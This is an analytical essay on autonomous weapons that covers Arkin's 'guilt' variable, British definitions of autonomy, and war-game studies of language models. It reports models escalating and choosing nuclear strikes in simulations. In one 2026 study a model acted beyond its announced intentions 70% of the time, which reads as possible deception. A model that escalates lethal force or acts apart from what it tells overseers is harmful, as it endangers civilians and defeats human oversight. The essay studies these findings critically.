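Another part of the system, the responsibility advisor, checks the operator's identity and training before a mission. It then displays the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator ticks a box to accept each obligation. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since training, then types a name to accept responsibility for the mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, offer this as a reply to Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes. They believe that making the assignment of responsibility explicit at every step solves the problem.

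A typed name settles who answers for the result, which is one of the four conditions of final human authority, but it does less for the other three. The operator knows what kinds of target the robot will attack but not who will be standing near them, and has evaluated a list of rules rather than a particular attack. It is also unclear how carefully people would read the list. To test the advisor, an experimenter posed as a naive user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues did not test whether the advice makes operators more likely to obey the law, and left that to further experiments.

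The operator can also override the governor. One person can stop the robot from firing immediately, but making it fire against the governor's ruling takes two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, who each send a coded authorisation. The operator must first read and tick off every prohibition that the shot would break, and the system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only by not firing.

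These conditions are demanding, because two people know what the target is and what the objections are, and both will have to explain themselves. But the conditions apply only to attacks that the governor has rejected. If the governor permits an attack, even wrongly, nobody has to look at it before the robot fires.

### The guilt rule

The "ethical adaptor" is a separate program that runs after the robot has fired. It compares the civilian harm that the governor forecast with the harm that the robot's sensors and people on the ground report afterwards. If the actual harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises a number called V_guilt. Criticism from an operator can raise it too. Unless an operator intervenes, the number never goes down during a mission. The rule is:

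IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

P_l-ethical is the set of lethal responses open to the robot, and ∅ is the empty set. Once the guilt variable passes the maximum, the robot may not use lethal force until people have reviewed the mission, though it can still do unarmed work such as reconnaissance. An operator might be able to lift the ban by explicitly taking responsibility for doing so. Below the maximum, the adaptor withdraws weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive.

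A second formula gives the size of each increase:

increase = a × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted total of friendly casualties, civilian casualties, any civilian casualties or damage to buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed, and the operator's criticism. θ is a threshold for the particular robot. The scaling factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions.

Arkin and colleagues adapted their guilt formula from one by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who used theirs to calculate the probability that a given person would feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin's version calculates an amount of guilt instead. The psychologists' formula predicted a feeling, and people could report whether they had it. The robot has no feeling to predict, so "guilt" in Arkin's version refers to the number itself.

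Suppose a drone carries bombs, missiles and a gun. It loses its bombs when V_guilt passes 30, its missiles at 75 and all its weapons at 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, θ is zero and no operator complains. The other values come from one of Arkin's simulated missions, where a was 0.75, each civilian death added 1, each step of civilian deaths above the allowance added 50, and each step of excess damage to buildings added 25. Arkin and colleagues describe their values as arbitrary. The three engagements below are invented.

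| Engagement | Forecast | Result | Increase | V_guilt | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bomb on an enemy unit | No civilian harm | One civilian dead, a house badly damaged | 0.75 × (1 + 50 + 25) = 57 | 57 | Missiles, gun |
| 2. Missile at a truck | Two civilian deaths, within the allowance | Two civilians dead | 0 | 57 | Missiles, gun |
| 3. Missile at a command post | No civilian harm | Three civilians dead, a shop badly damaged | 0.75 × (3 + 50 + 25) = 58.5 | 115.5 | None |

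The two deaths in the second engagement added no guilt because the program had forecast them. Arkin and colleagues intended this, since they want guilt to come only from unintended effects. In the first engagement, the death supplied 1 of the 76 points before scaling, and the other 75 came from harm beyond the allowance. The importance of the mission also matters a great deal. If *a* had been 0.25, the same three engagements would have brought the total to 38.5, and the drone would have lost only its bombs after killing six civilians.

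### The same run under another name

Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman compare this mechanism to a thermostat that cuts the heating at a set temperature. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), they point out that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name for the variable. In the run, this weapons disabler rose to 57 after the first engagement, and the program locked the bombs. It stayed at 57 after the second. After the third it reached 115.5, and the program locked the missiles and the gun.

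The word "guilt" changes how a reader understands the table, though the values are the same. A drone with guilt sounds as though it knows it has done wrong and will be more careful next time because it minds. The adaptor only subtracts the forecast damage from the reported damage, so two deaths that were correctly forecast add nothing. A guilty person might also be troubled by two deaths that they foresaw and went ahead with, perhaps more than by an accident. The word also places the fault in the drone, because guilt belongs to whoever did the wrong. With the name "weapons disabler", a reader is more likely to look for a person, because somebody must have set the limit at 100 and somebody must have thought that one dead civilian was not enough to reach it.

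Arkin and colleagues tried to prevent this misunderstanding. In a footnote to their description of the adaptor, they explain that the word refers to a variable and does not imply that the robot is "experiencing any internal sense of guilt as a human might". But in the main text they describe guilt as involving "the recognition that one's actions are bad", which describes human guilt but not the variable. They also contend that a robot made to follow the law of war strictly "does indeed exhibit compassion". In the final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin calls the whole system an artificial "conscience", and the quotation marks are his.

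Such qualifications tend to get lost. A press account reproduced in Moral Machines' *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009) reported that the robots would have "something akin to emotions–in particular, guilt". Even *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, a philosophical defence of Arkin's project, describes the ethical adaptor as the part that contains the law of armed conflict, when that is the ethical governor's function. The slip is small and easy to make, because both components have "ethical" in their names and neither name describes what the component does.

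Sharkey and Suchman call such names "wishful mnemonics", a term they borrow from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce, such as UNDERSTAND, and warned that a researcher who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested calling the routine something like G0034 instead and seeing whether it was still as easy to argue that the program understood anything.

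"Guilt" is a poor name by this test, since nobody who saw G0034 rise from 57 to 115.5 would think of remorse. "Governor" is a fairly good one, because Watt's device limited an engine and nobody supposed that it had good judgement. The word "ethical" is the misleading part. "Weapons disabler" isn't ideal either, because it describes what the variable does but not what raises it. A name like "unexpected-harm total" would tell a reader more than "guilt" or "weapons disabler".

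Renaming the guilt variable would not make the mechanism better or worse. A drone whose weapons are disabled after it kills more civilians than forecast is safer than the same drone without that limit, and Sharkey and Suchman's objection to the language is not an argument against the limit.

### Which bomb, and whether to drop it

Arkin has argued that robots could calculate proportionality better than people can. Sharkey and Suchman reply, in a separate objection to the governor, that this is true, at most, of the easy proportionality problem, which is choosing and aiming a munition to minimise collateral damage. The hard problem is the weighing the rule requires to decide whether to use force at all. It includes asking whether a strike might set back the wider campaign through its effect on the local population. Sharkey and Suchman want accountable commanders to make that judgement from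 experience, with a proper knowledge of the situation.

Arkin's prototype addresses the hard problem with a table of five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm. The table allows no civilian harm for targets at the lowest level of importance and a great deal for those at the highest. In one simulation, the drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The program tries possible release positions until it finds one from which the bomb would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die. The convoy is important enough for the table to allow limited harm, so the governor permits the attack.

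Finding the release position is the easy problem, and a computer may well do it better than a pilot. The rest depended on a table that someone had written, and on a level of importance that someone had given the convoy, before anyone knew about the taxi. Nobody judged whether destroying this convoy was worth the lives of these passengers, though one could defend setting the limits in advance as a policy, as one might defend a speed limit. The governor checked that a number was within its limit, which comes close to the purely numerical method that the US Joint Chiefs rule out where civilians may die.

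This problem also arises without robots. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Elke Schwarz (2025) argues that military practice in general is moving towards calculation. Schwarz says armies now treat permissible civilian harm as a sum, and compares this to the trolley problem, the thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill either five people or one. A human officer who applied Arkin's table without looking at the taxi would be no closer than the governor to solving the hard problem.

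Distinction, the requirement to tell combatants from civilians, raises a related difficulty. Sharkey and Suchman note that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions in essence defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and argue that no programmer could turn this into a recognition algorithm. Heller's point about visible signs is a fair reply where soldiers wear uniforms. Where fighters do not, the governor's rules would specify precisely what to do with a combatant but not how to identify one.

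### Whether human terms are harmless shorthand

Sharkey and Suchman object to talk of guilty robots mainly when it is used outside the lab as a basis for legal and political discussion. Governments at the Geneva talks have since adopted a principle against anthropomorphising autonomous weapons.

In *The Ethics of Terminology* (2023), the philosopher Ophelia Deroy examines the case for such language when public bodies use it. Her main example is "trustworthy AI", a phrase that a European Union expert group and many others have adopted. Trust between people involves more than reliability, since we expect someone we trust to mean well and can feel betrayed by them. Deroy asks what could justify "trustworthy" when "reliable" is available, and the same question applies to "guilt" and "weapons disabler".

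Calling the variable "guilt" cannot be justified on the grounds that the machine has that property or soon will. Arkin denies in a footnote that the robot feels guilt, and the variable is a running total, which it would remain even if future machines had feelings. On AI in general, Deroy finds no agreement that it has the relevant capacities and no reliable forecast of whether it will.

A better defence is that familiar words help the public to understand. Deroy accepts that this can justify a loose word, provided it makes communication more effective and leaves the audience better off. Officials speak of alcohol and drugs as if they were different things, because most people do, and it may be sensible to say "mushroom" to an audience that has never heard of mycelia. "Guilt" does convey quickly that the robot becomes more restricted after harming civilians. But it also wrongly suggests that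 the robot would hold back after deaths it had forecast, and a legislator deciding whether to allow such a weapon would need to know that it wouldn't. It would be accurate, and hardly technical, to say that the robot loses its weapons if the harm it does to civilians exceeds the program's prediction by too much.

Deroy's argument is about official communication, not what journalists or companies say. It probably doesn't cover a laboratory's name for a variable either, but a report to the army funding the research is closer to the cases Deroy means.

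The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is more concerned with who gets the blame. Its *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that when a policy calls a system's output its "judgement", readers lose sight of the people who chose the data, objectives and thresholds. It recommends verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank" for machines, reserving "decide" for actions with legal or material effects taken by a person or institution. Like Sharkey and Suchman, Brookings thinks the looser usage may be harmless in everyday conversation, and notes that some of the words, such as "agent" and "memory", began as technical terms.

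The invented mission illustrates Brookings's worry. The designer gave a civilian death a weight of 1, the commander set the limit at 100 and sent the drone out, and the program permitted three attacks, which killed six civilians, before it locked the weapons. If someone wrote only that the drone's guilt exceeded its limit and it stopped firing, an investigator relying on that account would not know to interview the designer or the commander.

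There is less evidence that such wording changes what people believe. The effects that Brookings describes come mostly from realistic voices, named personas and emotional chatbots, which are very different from a variable in a targeting program. Arkin's report to the Army is more relevant. In its online survey of military personnel, roboticists, policymakers and the public, which closed in 2007, 49% of respondents thought that guilt would be beneficial in a military robot. Respondents blamed robots less than any other party for lethal errors, yet 40% still held an autonomous robot responsible for its own errors to a significant or very significant extent. These answers suggest that many people were already willing to put some of the blame on the machine, and would have had little reason to question a name that implied it could be at fault, but they cannot show that the word "guilt" misled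 anyone.

Technical terms are not always an improvement on human ones. Arkin and colleagues write of the "likelihood of target neutralization", which often means the chance that the people in the target will die. To understand what a weapon does, a reader needs accurate terms for its program and ordinary words for what happens to its victims.

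## The British definition that required a machine to understand intent

Arkin gave a human name to a variable that had nothing human about it, whereas the British Ministry of Defence, from 2011, reserved the word "autonomous" for machines with something close to human understanding. No machine had that understanding, so by this definition no weapon was autonomous, however much it did without a person.

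### Automated and autonomous

In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note on drones, the Ministry of Defence complained that companies used "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably, and offered its own definitions. An automated system follows "a pre-defined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, though a person may still supervise it. People can predict its overall activity but perhaps not each action.

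That could describe a drone that is told to watch a valley and plans its own route, but the ministry excluded this reading in the next paragraph. "Autonomous systems will, in effect, be self-aware", it wrote, and they must achieve "the same level of situational understanding as a human". No drone in service or in development qualified. The ministry expected engineers to build systems with very complex rules and call them autonomous, and it told staff to keep calling these systems automated unless they had human levels of understanding. It also thought that automated systems would probably come to do broadly the same things as self-aware ones and be easier to certify. Two drones could therefore behave alike and only one of them be autonomous. This makes the definition hard for an arms inspector to apply, because an inspector can test what a weapon does but not whether it is self-aware.

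The ministry used its own terms inconsistently. In one paragraph it called Phalanx and its land-based version, C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, "fully automated", but several pages later it gave C-RAM as an example of "autonomous weapon systems". Within weeks the campaign group Drone Wars UK (2011) pointed out that many scientists meant something substantially different by autonomy from what the ministry meant.

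Doctrine notes are provisional and, as Ian Shields explains in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, are checked less rigorously than formal doctrine. But the definition lasted. At the Geneva talks in 2016, British diplomats described a machine that would understand what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why" (reproduced in Taddeo and Blanchard, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2022). The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), which was full doctrine, then repeated the 2011 wording but left out the accompanying remark about self-awareness.

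### A radar-hunting munition under two tests

A loitering munition, such as the Israeli Harpy, is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that the Harpy was among the two or three weapons in service that delegates in Geneva usually cited as apparently autonomous.

In an invented example, an officer loads a munition of the same kind with a search area and a library of enemy radar signals, then launches it. Nobody can call it back after launch. It circles for two hours until two radars switch on. The software matches both signals to the library and ranks one above the other. The munition then dives on the higher-ranked radar, although nobody has approved an attack on that particular one.

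Under the British test, the munition is automated:

1. It does not understand intent. The officer wants to open a gap in the air defences for a bombing raid at dawn. The munition holds coordinates and signal patterns, and nothing about a raid. If the commander cancels the raid, the munition will attack anyway.
2. It follows rules that people set beforehand: search, match, rank, dive.
3. It therefore fails the test for autonomy. It would still fail if engineers added software to recognise unfamiliar radars, or let twenty munitions share out the targets among themselves, unless somebody could show that it had human levels of understanding.

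Under the American test, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. The munition did that after its launch, so it is autonomous. But "select" is a loose word too. The political scientist Heather Roff complained to Conn that nobody knows whether it means the same as "detect". A lawyer could argue that the officer selected the targets by loading the library, even though the officer chose only a type of radar and did not know which one would switch on.

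The same gap shows a flaw in the British ministry's idea of an automated system, which was that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. The officer knows every rule in the munition but still cannot predict which radar it will strike, or whether that radar will be parked beside a school.

### What the promise covered

In 2017 the ministry stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". It added that no such systems existed and that they were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all". Britain could still have bought the radar-hunting munitions without breaking this promise. The campaign group Article 36, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, said that such statements "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on Britain's freedom to build increasingly autonomous weapons.

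The ministry also promised, independently of the definition, that British weapons would "always be under human control". That could have been a real restriction, but the ministry explained that a person is always involved in setting the parameters of a weapon operating in an automatic mode. The officer who loaded the signal library has done that. Setting parameters in advance may be enough for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, but it is hardly enough for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours.

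The ministry's 2011 promise was arguably stricter. The ministry said, without mentioning understanding, that it had no intention of developing systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". It also admitted that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the law of war. Whether the promise forbade that step depends on whether a launch order counts as human intervention.

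### The Lords and the government

In 2018, the artificial intelligence committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, called the British definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world's and wanted it changed within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. Army Technology quotes the committee's warning that, without an agreed definition, Britain could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

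In reply to a later parliamentary question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the government said that the Geneva group had not agreed on a definition either. This was true but did not address the committee's request, which was only for a definition the same as, or similar to, those other countries used. In a 2018 paper on combining people and machines, which Taddeo and Blanchard cite, the ministry itself wrote that there was no clear and universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, although its doctrine had depended on such a boundary for seven years.

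The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with *UK Air Power*. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that the 2022 text softens the definition, though it remains narrower than the American one. They also report that it repeats that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop any. The radar-hunting munition might fall outside that statement even if "autonomous" is read broadly, because in both earlier publications the ministry did not count a weapon as an unmanned aircraft if its main purpose was to deliver a warhead and it was not expected to return.

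Other official definitions overlapped with this one. Britain adopted NATO's, under which an autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals", but Taddeo and Blanchard found that it also kept its earlier ones. The government's defence laboratory defines autonomy as a system's use of AI to determine its course of action "by making its own decisions", according to POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for members of Parliament. Almost any AI-guided weapon might meet that definition, but the radar-hunting munition might not, since it can work with an ordinary signal library instead of AI.

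A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023 and asked the government to adopt a definition, even a provisional one. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the committee argued that any new definition should leave out "higher level intent and direction", because machines might never meet that standard and many other states used different wording. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* insisted that accountability "can never be delegated to a machine". This is a sound principle about who answers for an attack, but it doesn't define which weapons are autonomous. When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Lord Browne complained that they still had to guess at the government's approach, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report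 Debate* (2024). He said NATO's wording did not help much because it left "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable" unexplained.

The more useful part of current British policy avoids the word "autonomous". The government refers instead to "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". One witness, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, thought other countries might adopt the phrase. It describes weapons by what they do, so it plainly covers the radar-hunting munition, but it leaves open how much human involvement is appropriate.

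The use of "autonomy" has since changed. In 2017 the ministry wanted "increasing automation, not autonomy". In its strategy for drones that work alongside crewed aircraft, the RAF now declares "a clear intent to further develop autonomy" and describes the technology as ready. Much of what the RAF calls autonomy is probably what the ministry used to call automation, so the difference between the two documents may not mean that Britain has reversed its policy.

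### Which other definitions set a high bar

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions from states and international organisations. Canada's is the closest to the old British one, since it requires a machine to act on its "understanding of the world, itself, and the situation". France and China also have demanding definitions, but these depend mostly on the absence of human control.

China's 2018 position paper lists five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The weapon carries a lethal payload, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once started. It kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", and it learns on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and using one that cannot tell targets apart would already be illegal. A manufacturer could escape the definition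 by fitting an off switch. China has supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but under this definition the ban would restrict China about as little as Britain's promise restricted Britain. The Chinese army's 2011 definition was far broader, covering weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

Applying the definitions to the invented munition shows how far apart they are.

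| Source of definition | Main requirement | Is the munition covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 and 2017 | Understands higher-level intent | No |
| Canada, 2018 | Understands the world, itself and the situation | No |
| China, 2018 | Five characteristics, including indiscriminate killing | No, since it attacks only listed signals |
| France, 2016 | No link to the chain of command, and probably able to learn | Probably not, as France said no such weapon existed |
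| Norway, 2017 | Searches for and attacks targets without an operator, outside tight limits of space and time | Probably |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Attacks targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop it after launch | Yes |
| United States, 2012, and ICRC, 2016 | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |

Like the ICRC, Israel objects to saying that weapons "decide", and it told the Geneva talks in 2018 that humans always make the decisions. This position avoids the anthropomorphism in the British and Canadian definitions, but it does not help identify which weapons need rules, and a government could use it to defend any weapon.

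### The case for a high bar

Phalanx selects and engages targets by itself, so a ban on all weapons that do this would remove it from warships. The ministry argued in 2011 that a person could not react in time to incoming fire, and that the damage C-RAM prevents justifies the risk of running it automatically. In 2017 it added that the automatic modes of both systems work within very limited parameters and are only for destroying incoming rockets in self-defence. People would die if a treaty prohibited these systems, and states that rely on them would not sign it. Lundgren and Wood, who have no stake in the British position, agree that definitions like the American one are very broad. Such definitions cover missile interceptors, missiles that home on radars and even landmines, and armies have used some of these weapons for decades. The British definition keeps all of them out of a ban by requiring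 human-like understanding.

But the British definition also excludes nearly every other weapon. Phalanx falls outside it because it does not understand anything, and a drone that hunted people through a town by the shape of their bodies would fall outside it for the same reason. Phalanx is acceptable because it fires at missiles, close to the ship, usually with an operator watching. Such defensive systems are a good reason for an exemption, but a state can base the exemption on these features rather than on a lack of understanding. Norway's definition does this by excluding weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time.

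A test of understanding also becomes harder to apply as machines improve. In 2011 the ministry reported a consensus that artificial intelligence was five to fifteen years away. In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI systems were very unlikely ever to gain the cognitive capabilities in the British definition. Language models can now take a broad instruction, work out the steps and describe its purpose. A weapon built around such a model might pass the test if "understanding" means behaving this way. If the word means self-awareness, there is no agreed way to check for it, and a government that wanted the weapon would have good reason to prefer that reading.

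### Definitions fitted to a purpose

Lundgren and Wood think the search for one correct definition has helped slow the talks. They propose a broad base definition to which people can add details to suit their purpose. One of their requirements is that nobody should write a definition to guarantee that the weapon does not yet exist, and the British definition is their main example of this fault.

The base definition covers machine-based weapons that, if working properly and once activated, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" excludes combat dogs, which the American wording would arguably include. The condition about working properly keeps a weapon covered by the rules when it breaks down. The additions specify details such as how autonomous the weapon is and at which steps of an attack, whether its designers meant it for use against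 people or objects, and whether it can move.

Under this scheme, the radar-hunting munition is a mobile weapon against objects, autonomous from finding the target to hitting it. Phalanx is a defensive weapon against objects, fixed to a ship. A treaty could ban weapons that target people, confine the munition to areas without civilians, and leave Phalanx unrestricted, while calling all of them autonomous.

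Lundgren and Wood criticize rival definitions too harshly. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition requires a weapon to be able to change its internal states without another agent's direct intervention. The ability to change the rules by which it does so is optional, and Taddeo and Blanchard state that a system running on fixed rules can qualify. Lundgren and Wood nevertheless object that the definition prejudges the debate, because nobody could lawfully use a weapon that rewrites itself in the field.

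A more serious difficulty is that governments could have the old dispute again, this time over the additions. One addition is a level of autonomy, which the proposal leaves as "level n". A state could insist that a ban begin only at the level where a machine understands its commander's intent, and the ban would then cover no more than Britain's promise did. But the state would have to admit that the radar-hunting munition is an autonomous weapon and explain why it should be allowed to keep that munition.

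## Language models that argue like commanders

Britain's old definition required a machine to understand its commander's intent. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a sensible paragraph about that intent, compare several courses of action and recommend one. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the US Department of Defense tested five such models on military planning in a simulated conflict. The models' output can read like the work of an experienced officer, so readers can easily assume that something like an officer's judgement produced it.

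### How a model learns to write this way

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model is given part of a text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the word the author used. Developers repeat this over a vast amount of human writing, including Cold War books on nuclear strategy. If a prompt says a rival has put its missiles on alert, the likely continuations include arguments about credibility and resolve, because strategists have written thousands of pages of them.

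In the second stage, people compare the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer, which makes it more likely. Developers also reward newer models for solving problems correctly.

A well-argued recommendation is good evidence that the model can argue competently about an unfamiliar situation, but weaker evidence that the argument led to the recommendation. A model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so reasons that come before a recommendation can affect it. Researchers have to change the reasons and see whether the recommendation changes to find out whether they did. The text gives almost no evidence about whether the model cares what happens, since a model trained on the writing of people who cared would produce much the same words either way.

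### The war games of 2024

Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run an invented country for 14 turns. On each turn, every copy generated private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. (When researchers write that a model "chose" an action, they mean its output named that action.) The team ran the game ten times for every combination of five models and three opening situations, and scored each action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

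All five models escalated early, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral situation rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 with only the first stage of training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Its explanation for one strike was that many countries have such weapons, followed by "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

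The second stage of training therefore seems to change what a model does as well as how it sounds, but it does not guarantee restraint. GPT-3.5 had been through both stages, and its average score in the neutral situation was slightly higher than GPT-4-Base's. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the training texts may favour escalation because scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

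Their games had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 experts from military, government, intelligence and academic backgrounds, who played in 48 teams. In the game, an American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommends when to fire and how extensively to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team plans what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, usually by writing out a discussion among six imaginary players before choosing.

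Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine. Like the experts, all three models changed their choices depending on whether China was trying to escalate. But all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Oddly, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

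Lamparth and colleagues varied the ages, genders and professions of the imaginary players in the game, and then described whole teams as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any model's choices. The imaginary players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue. A real team of pacifists would surely have played differently from a team of sociopaths, so where the models matched the experts, they were reproducing what a typical team does rather than what the people described to them would have done.

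Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether the models wrote the discussions to fit choices they were going to make anyway. If so, the length of the discussion should not matter. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, so the researchers concluded that there was no apparent after-the-fact reasoning. This is fair evidence that the written words affected the choices, but it doesn't show that the arguments did, because longer discussions also made the models choose more actions in total. Length alone may have pushed them towards doing more, whatever the imaginary players said.

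### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

Those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Over 329 turns, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

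In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models and used nuclear weapons in few of them. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games. Payne suspects that the second stage of training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that pressure can overcome, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

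Payne's rules may explain part of the escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game, so conceding was mostly a way to lose. No people played the game, so Payne can compare the models only with history, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

Payne credits the models with deception and self-awareness, and writes of their strategic assessments that "This is not anthropomorphism, but direct observation". But Payne directly observed only text and gaps between the models' announcements and actions. In the middle range of escalation, for instance, Claude went further than it had announced 70% of the time. That pattern is worrying whether or not it counts as deception. The evidence for self-awareness is weaker. Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style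 was a tool it used intentionally, but the phrase comes from the briefing's description of the leader Gemini was playing. GPT-5.2 described an opponent as having "dangerously high risk tolerance", repeating its briefing almost exactly. Payne presents such assessments as having emerged organically.

Each model played both leaders, a cautious president and an unpredictable premier, and Payne found that it kept its characteristic behaviour in both roles. As in the 2024 experiment, describing a different person to the models seems to have changed their writing more than their choices.

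Three games reached strategic nuclear war, but Gemini chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. Payne's rule for simulating accidents, which randomly replaced some actions with more extreme ones, turned both into strategic nuclear war. Payne explains this in the main text but writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, so anyone who read only the footnotes would wrongly blame the model.

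A later study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, posed as multiple-choice questions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model selected using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models selected threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. The format probably accounts for some of the difference from Payne's games, since each question stood alone and there was no opponent who kept escalating.

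Here the decision-maker was a country rather than a person, and the choice of country did affect the models' answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account.

They also asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Each answer came with a short rationale, so on those questions the same model argued both for a nuclear option and for an alternative, given identical facts. An officer who changed a recommendation overnight could say what had changed, but a model may have no such reason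 to give, because these models pick their words partly at random.

### Right once and right every time

The newest models are more dependable, at least on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The paper put each question to each model six times, then calculated how often a single answer was right and how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

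| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

These figures do not show that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues deliberately used questions that some model had already got wrong, and nobody asked people the same questions repeatedly. On a single try, people answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' overall results. The gap matters for weapons because a targeting system does the same job thousands of times, and an army that knows only the single-try figure cannot tell how often the system will fail on a slightly different street.

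About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its score for all 16 answers by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only three on vision tasks. A model may therefore mistake a rake for a rifle and then reason well from that mistake.

Some models also worked out the right answer step by step and then gave a different one. Kelly and colleagues found this in 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all of which involved smaller models. In those cases, at least, the written reasoning did not determine the answer.

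In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, language models did worse on harder problems. They made substantially worse decisions in urban settings and often abandoned military doctrine when one side was far stronger than the other.

### Agents that select what the commander sees

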